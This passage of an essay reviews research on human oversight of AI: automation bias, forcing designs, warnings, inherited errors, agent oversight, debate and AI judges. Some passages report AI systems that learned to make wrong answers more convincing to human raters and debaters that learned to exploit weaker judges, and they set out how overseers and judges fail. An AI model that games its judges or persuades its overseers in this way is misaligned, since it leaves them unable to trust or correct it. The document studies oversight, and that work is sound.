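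The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient. The figures for meals where the AI was right are estimates calculated from the other two columns.

| | AI wrong | AI right | All meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | about 40% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | about 72% | 56% |
| Forcing design | 27% | about 67% | 57% |

The forcing designs more than tripled people's accuracy when the AI was wrong, though people with no AI still did much better on those meals. But people with a forcing design also seem to have rejected more good suggestions, so their overall accuracy was about the same.

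If people kept responding in the same way, forcing would improve accuracy only with an AI that was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. With an AI that was wrong once in 20 meals, forcing would lower accuracy from about 69% to 65%. These figures are rough because they rest on small differences, but forcing seems to suit unreliable systems, or decisions in which accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

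The design in which people choose first resembles advice in *Noise*, where Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein recommend that people record their own judgement before they see anyone else's, so that it stays independent. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between this design and the other two, so their experiment doesn't show that choosing first works better than a pause. In the farming trial, many analysts who had already taken a side still switched when the agent disagreed. A written first judgement would at least have shown their employer that they had switched.

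Buçinca and colleagues report that forcing mainly benefited people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy thinking hard. This held when participants had to choose both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised this group's accuracy from 2% to 11%. The other participants' accuracy rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. On the easier question of which ingredient to remove, both groups improved by about 20 percentage points.

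People found the forcing designs more complex. The more people trusted and liked a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. But average ratings for trust and liking were only slightly lower with forcing, and the differences weren't significant. These participants used each design for 13 meals, and people might dislike forcing more if they had to wait 30 seconds hundreds of times a day.

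Forcing people to reflect doesn't always help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three designs meant to force reflection failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition, who tend not to enjoy effortful thinking.

### Warnings

Warnings tempt companies because they cost almost nothing and the AI Act imposes a duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings about the AI itself in three experiments. Participants diagnosed an imaginary disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark cells or more light ones. A simulated AI gave the right answer for 50 of 60 samples but always got one kind of sample wrong. Participants then judged 25 more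 samples without the AI.

In the first experiment, the researchers told some of the 175 students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and gave the rest no figure. On the samples that the AI got wrong, the three groups erred 13%, 20% and 29% of the time, respectively. Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy rate, but the difference between the first two groups could easily be due to chance.

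In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes reduced errors on those samples from about 30% to 17%. The third experiment repeated the warning with 243 people and added a group who worked without AI throughout. The table shows how often each group was wrong on the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong.

| Group | With the AI on | After the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
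| AI, with a warning | 32% | 15% |
| AI, without a warning | 35% | 24% |
| No AI | 4% | 6% |

This time the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute conclude that it protected people afterwards, because the warned group did not differ significantly from people who had never had AI help, while the unwarned group did. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this experiment alone is weak evidence that the warning helped.

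Participants may not have needed a warning that the AI made mistakes. In the third experiment, more than 80% of people in both AI groups said they had noticed errors, and on average they put the error rate at about 20%, close to the true rate of 17%. They knew roughly how often the AI was wrong but still didn't correct its mistakes. A more specific warning, such as one that named the kind of sample the AI got wrong, might have helped more, but the provider would have to know about the fault.

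In their first experiment, Vicente and Matute found no sign that warnings led people to reject good advice, but the task was so easy that people could see when the advice was right. They also cite research in which a warning about bias made people trust an AI model less even though the model was fair. A bank that puts the same warning on all its software may therefore reduce its staff's trust in the systems that work well.

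### Errors that outlast the AI

Vicente and Matute (2023) used the same kind of task in an earlier study, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, and found that people continued to make an AI's errors after they stopped using it. In one experiment, people using the AI misjudged 35% of the samples it got wrong, compared with 6% for people working alone. After the researchers switched the AI off, those who had used it still misjudged 18% of these samples, compared with 5% for the others. The former AI users also leaned towards the AI's mistake on new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells.

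In another experiment, half of the participants did the task alone before the AI began to advise them. This practice did not protect them, because their error rate on the critical samples still rose from 7% to 37% once they had the AI's advice. The other half started with the advice, and their error rate fell only from 37% to 33% when they then worked alone.

People may have learned the AI's rule from its answers, or they may have needed time to start looking carefully again. The unaided test came straight after the aided one, so the study cannot show whether the effect lasts for days. Experienced doctors might also be harder to mislead than the students and online workers who took part.

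If the effect does last, it weakens two common safeguards. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly work without AI to keep up their skills, but this would not necessarily rid them of errors they had learned from the AI. A second opinion from a colleague who uses the same system would also be less independent than it looks, even if that colleague judged the case without the system.

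### Accountable for what?

People who expect to justify a decision have a reason to check it, but making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect in the 1998 study. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, then varied what students were accountable for. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission than those who were not accountable. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as response speed, did not help in the same way.

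This is a practical problem for employers because speed is easier to measure than accuracy, and targets like those in Australia's Robodebt scheme reward speed. An employer who wants accuracy has to find out which decisions were right, for instance by planting test items or auditing a sample.

Reviewers also have to be equally accountable for accepting and rejecting the machine's answer. Requiring a report only when they override it encourages them to approve. Asking for a short reason in a random sample of both acceptances and rejections would avoid this, though it would take more time.

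Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies of automation bias in work with AI. They conclude that explanations often make people more accepting of a system without making their decisions more accurate, and that getting people to verify the system's answers is more promising. That fits the maze experiments, in which explanations worked when they helped people verify the answer.

### Three months of overseeing a chatbot

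Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, so they can't show what happens when oversight becomes part of someone's job. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with statistics exercises, and each tutor had to read at least five of its conversations a week and comment on how it should have behaved.

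The tutors found the work manageable but repetitive, and they didn't know whether their comments changed anything. After two months, the researchers gave them a new interface that let them choose which conversations to review, save some for later, share interesting ones with each other and message students. Tutors also received feedback on their comments, and the researchers used those comments to revise the assistant's instructions once.

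Tutors most valued being able to choose conversations and share them with colleagues. They still doubted that their reviews mattered, because the assistant did not keep changing in response. They also lacked a common standard. One tutor noticed treating something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. A better screen can't supply that standard, because the lecturer or the university has to decide what the assistant should do.

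Faas and colleagues did not measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught, so their study is evidence about what makes oversight bearable, not how well it works. Whether people find the work bearable probably affects how carefully they do it, but they can enjoy it and still miss errors. The tutors also used the new interface for only about three weeks. Several enjoyed learning from the assistant's answers, and Faas and colleagues warn that this could make their judgement less independent of the system they were checking. Vicente and Matute's results make that worry more plausible.

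The way people review an AI system's decisions can make oversight unpleasant. In earlier workshops, reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), groups of computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to concentrate on borderline marks or on the kinds of answer the AI was likely to get wrong.

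### From single answers to agents

The participants in the studies by Bansal, Vasconcelos, Buçinca, and Vicente and Matute all judged one recommendation at a time. Only a few studies have tested remedies on people who review an AI's plans or a record of its actions.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review an AI system's plan for a writing task, along with the draft it produced. Before the review, some participants answered questions about what the plan assumed, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and the rest did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Doing both seemed to add no benefit and may have made things worse. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful,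 so an employer who asked staff which design to use would probably pick the less effective one.

A question about assumptions would suit the programmer whose agent is about to "clean up old branches", because the agent has assumed the request covers the shared server. But Ghosh's participants were reviewing writing they could still correct, and the experiment didn't test people who had to stop an irreversible action.

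*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studied agents that use websites on a person's behalf. Twelve people tried three kinds of summary of an agent's actions. They found the most errors with a "specification" summary, which they also liked best. Summaries that emphasised the overall process over the individual steps made overreliance worse. An agent's account of its method can sound sensible even if it clicked the wrong button. With so few participants, the ranking of the three designs is tentative.

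*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports that the 17 developers in its interview study already set limits on agents beforehand, plan work with them, watch them run and review the results. The study did not test whether any of these habits catches more errors.

The time a remedy takes also grows with the number of actions. A 30-second wait would be practical before the 48 or so actions a day that an automated reviewer might block, but not before all 10,000. Asking people what a command assumes would also be practical only for the smaller number. No experiment has yet shown whether people would still think about that question after answering it a hundred times.

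## Can people judge AI work they could not have done themselves?

Most of the people in these experiments were checking work they could have done themselves. Vicente and Matute's participants could tell dark cells from light ones without help, and someone who doubted the AI's way out of a maze could trace another. A person with no medical training who reads an AI system's advice about surgery can't work out the answer themselves. As AI systems become more capable, experts will increasingly be in the same position.

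### When checking is easier than doing

A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. Some AI work is also easier to check than to do. If an AI system writes a proof that the proof checker Lean can check, people can rely on it even if they could never have found it themselves. They only have to make sure that it proves the theorem they asked about.

A policy recommendation is much harder to check. Suppose an AI system recommends that the farming cooperative end its advisory service. The board can't observe how the same farms would have done without the service, and the effects of ending it may take years to appear. The right choice also depends on how much the board cares about small farms. Checking the recommendation properly would mean repeating much of the analysis behind it.

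Many tasks have some parts that are easy to check and others that are hard. Anyone with the data and the code can rerun the cooperative's analysis and see whether the numbers match the report, but only someone who understands the analysis could notice that the code left out the wrong farms.

### Debate and critique

Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. One idea is to have AI help with the checking. In critique, a second AI system looks for flaws in the first one's answer, and a person decides whether each flaw is real. If the person can't tell, another system can criticise the criticism.

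Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, turns this into a contest:

1. Two copies of an AI system receive the same question and defend different answers.
2. They argue for a fixed number of rounds, each replying to what the other has said.
3. A person reads the arguments and picks an answer.
4. If the developer is using debate for training, the copy whose answer the person picked receives a reward.

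The hope is that a false answer is harder to defend than a true one, because the opponent can attack its weakest step and the judge has to understand only that step. One debater might tell the cooperative's board that the advisory service raised yields by 5%. The other might reply that the enrolled farms were already improving faster before they joined. A board member who could not have done the analysis can check the earlier yields to see who is right. But this fails if an argument is so long and complicated that the opponent can't find the faulty step.

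Irving and Amanda Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that the success of schemes of this kind depends on how people reason. If people prefer confident speakers, or believe whatever fits their existing opinions, the better argument may lose. They concluded that researchers need to test such schemes in experiments with people.

### Judges who could not read the story

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported an early success. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they weren't allowed to read, choosing between a right answer and a tempting wrong one. AI debaters could read the story and quote from it, and a tool marked each quotation that matched the text. For comparison, some judges questioned a single AI adviser, which defended the right answer half the time and the wrong one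 the other half.

| Help | People's accuracy | AI judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

People who can read the stories get about 89% of such questions right, so debate made up for nearly all of the accuracy the judges lost by not being able to read them. The 21 human judges were chosen from 30 recruits after training and a test.

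The judges lacked information, though, not ability. They could have answered the questions themselves if they had read the story, and they could trust the marked quotations. A board member may have all the data and still not understand a statistical argument based on it. Results have been weaker when judges had the same information as the debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier research on AI judges, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

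Carro and colleagues ran their own experiments with 507 human judges, none of them experts on the topics debated. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debates were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life", and neither side had a hidden text to quote from. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

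Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Carro and colleagues see this as support for using debate to oversee AI, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. If judges had lost confidence in their first answers and guessed, their accuracy would have risen from 41% to 50%, more than half of the improvement. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, and with so few, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The judges with a single adviser also started about ten points higher, so they had fewer mistakes to correct.

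Pooling judgements seemed to help. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when the researchers combined several people's answers on the same debate in a weighted vote.

### Twenty minutes of research per question

In both experiments the single adviser was wrong half the time, so a judge who always agreed would have scored 50%. Real AI systems are right far more often, which makes it much harder to outscore a judge who always agrees with them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested people under these more realistic conditions in *Confirmation Bias*.

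In one study, 106 British freelancers answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They knew that GPT-4's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

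People with the list were right 73% of the time, people without it 74%, and GPT-4 75%. After roughly 16 hours of research each, participants were no more accurate than if they had copied all of GPT-4's answers.

The research also made people more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they were learning something. But many treated finding no contrary evidence as support for the AI. One participant, who had become more certain of a wrong answer, wrote that nothing "specifically disputed" it. The list gave limited help with this, because experts thought only 39% of its questions about the wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

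In an earlier experiment with 192 people and an older model, Recchia and colleagues tested something closer to debate. The AI alone was right 75% of the time. People who could chat with it were right 69% of the time, and people who also saw its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time. A single round of arguments is a weak version of debate, and neither experiment tested a full one.

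They also offer a new explanation for an influential result from 2022, in which people chatting with an AI model did better on difficult questions than either people or the model alone. Participants may have answered the questions they already knew and copied the model's answers to the rest. Suppose someone knows the answers to 20 of 100 two-option questions, and the model is right 75% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. This strategy gets 80 right (20 plus 75% of 80), compared with 75 for the model alone and about 60 for the person alone, guessing the rest. The person corrects the model only on questions they could have answered without help, so the strategy stops beating the model once the model gets all of those questions right.

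In support of this, Recchia and colleagues found that participants in the 2022 study who exchanged more messages with the model about a factual question were less likely to answer it correctly. But this could also be because people sent more messages about the questions they found hardest.

### Training on people's approval

Mitchell and colleagues fear that training on people's approval will teach AI agents to produce work that people check less. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found something similar in 2024. Training a model on human approval made its wrong answers more convincing to the people evaluating them.

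Khan and colleagues found a similar problem without training the model. They had it write up to 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. With a single adviser, AI judges became less accurate as the arguments became more persuasive. In debates they became more accurate, because the extra persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent.

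Researchers have since used debate to train AI systems, and Carro and colleagues describe two such studies from 2026. Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training reduced this exploitation compared with a standard method in which an AI gives the feedback.

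Debate may still stop working as the gap in ability between system and judge widens. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites Engels and colleagues, who compared four oversight games. The overseer succeeded most often in debate, but succeeded less often in every game as the other side grew stronger.

### Researchers checking published research

The people in these studies were mostly amateurs at the task. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment in which professionals checked social science research. At seven events in 2024, 288 researchers worked in 103 teams, usually of three. Each team had seven hours to reproduce some results of a published study from its data and code, look for coding errors and suggest further tests of its conclusions.

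Some teams used no AI, and others could use ChatGPT however they liked. The "AI-led" teams had to work through ChatGPT and were not allowed to read the article, the data or the code themselves.

| | No AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
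| Teams that suggested two good further tests | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The poor results of the AI-led teams are now mostly of historical interest, because those teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and current models are far better at this kind of work. The result for the AI-assisted teams may matter for longer. They could read everything the teams without AI could read, yet they found fewer than half as many major errors. The differences in minor errors could be due to chance.

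AI help made no measurable difference when teams tried to reproduce the results, a task in which they could check their numbers against the published ones. It seems to have made them worse at finding major errors, and a team gets no sign that it has missed one. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that researchers with ChatGPT may have felt less responsible for the outcome, while those without it may have tried harder because they had something to prove. All participants became co-authors however well they did, so they had little other reason to keep looking. A team with a better model might find more errors than people do alone, but if its members still searched less carefully, they would miss more of the errors the model missed.

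### Can AI judges fill the gap?

If people can't judge some kinds of work, perhaps another AI system can. Automated reviewers already judge routine commands, and a company can test these reviewers by planting dangerous commands. Testing a reviewer is much harder when the work has no agreed right answer.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether an AI judge could tell which of two AI safety research proposals a researcher had preferred. They note that developers may need AI to do such research if AI development speeds up, and that choosing a poor project can waste months. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored them. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

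The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices on 60% of 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree on 77%. Most of the other models scored close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Those two were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so general ability seems to be a poor guide to a model's score here. The margin of error on 92 pairs is about ten points either way, which makes small differences between models meaningless.

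Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other's preferences only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues reached 77% by keeping only pairs on which a researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. On an ordinary pair of proposals, experienced researchers may be little better than the models at predicting one another's opinions.

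Some of the models' mistakes were plain faults. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed that question, accuracy improved by 17 points, but they tested this on only 18 pairs.

A commenter on *TASTE: Can AI Models Judge AI Safety Research Proposals?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance. The commenter estimates that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and says that the best model wrote little and could not search the web. The researchers also benefited from a discussion stage that the models did not have.

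A low score does not prove that a model has poor judgement, because the "right" answer is one researcher's opinion. A model might choose the proposal that would have turned out better, and nobody would know unless someone carried out both.

Models do much better when researchers can measure the outcome. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open problems in AI research. Both groups designed a series of experiments, which a separate AI agent ran. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same result, although the estimated advantage ranges from 1.15 to 4.4 times. This makes it harder to attribute models' low TASTE scores to a general lack of research judgement, but designing experiments on a fixed problem is a different skill from choosing which problem to study.

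### Better informed or better persuaded?

Suppose people are deciding whether to accept an AI system's answers to questions they couldn't have answered themselves, and the system is right 75% of the time. The table compares two hypothetical kinds of help.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Help that persuades | 80% | 63% | 69% |
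| Help that informs | 80% | 20% | 80% |

Persuasive help makes people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Their d′, a measure of how well they tell right answers from wrong ones, does not improve, but their share of correct decisions rises from 60% to 69% because most of the answers are right. An experiment that reported only this rise would seem to show that the help worked, even though people would have made 75% of decisions correctly by accepting every answer.

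Researchers can tell the two kinds of help apart only if they report results for right and wrong answers separately, or make right and wrong answers equally common. If the system in the table were right only half the time, people given persuasive help would make 59% of decisions correctly, slightly fewer than with no help. Khan's debates meet this standard because the right answer and the wrong one had equally able advocates. Judges who were merely easy to persuade would not have reached 88% accuracy. Recchia's participants became more confident in both right and wrong answers after doing research, but more so in right ones, so they were partly informed and partly persuaded.

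A convincing demonstration that people can judge such work would use questions that the judges could not answer even with all the relevant information, and an AI system trained to win their approval. Judges aided by an oversight method would have to reject more of the system's wrong answers than unaided judges did, without rejecting more of its right ones. They would also have to make more correct decisions than people who copied the system's answers, and keep that advantage as the system improved. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using such a method had beaten an ordinary adviser that was built on a leading model and picked which answer to defend.

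Such a test needs questions with known answers, and many policy recommendations have none. Researchers could use past decisions whose results are now known, such as whether a training programme raised wages, and choose cases that neither the judges nor the AI had seen. That would test how well people judge the factual part of a recommendation, but not whether they had been persuaded to care more about wages than about something else.
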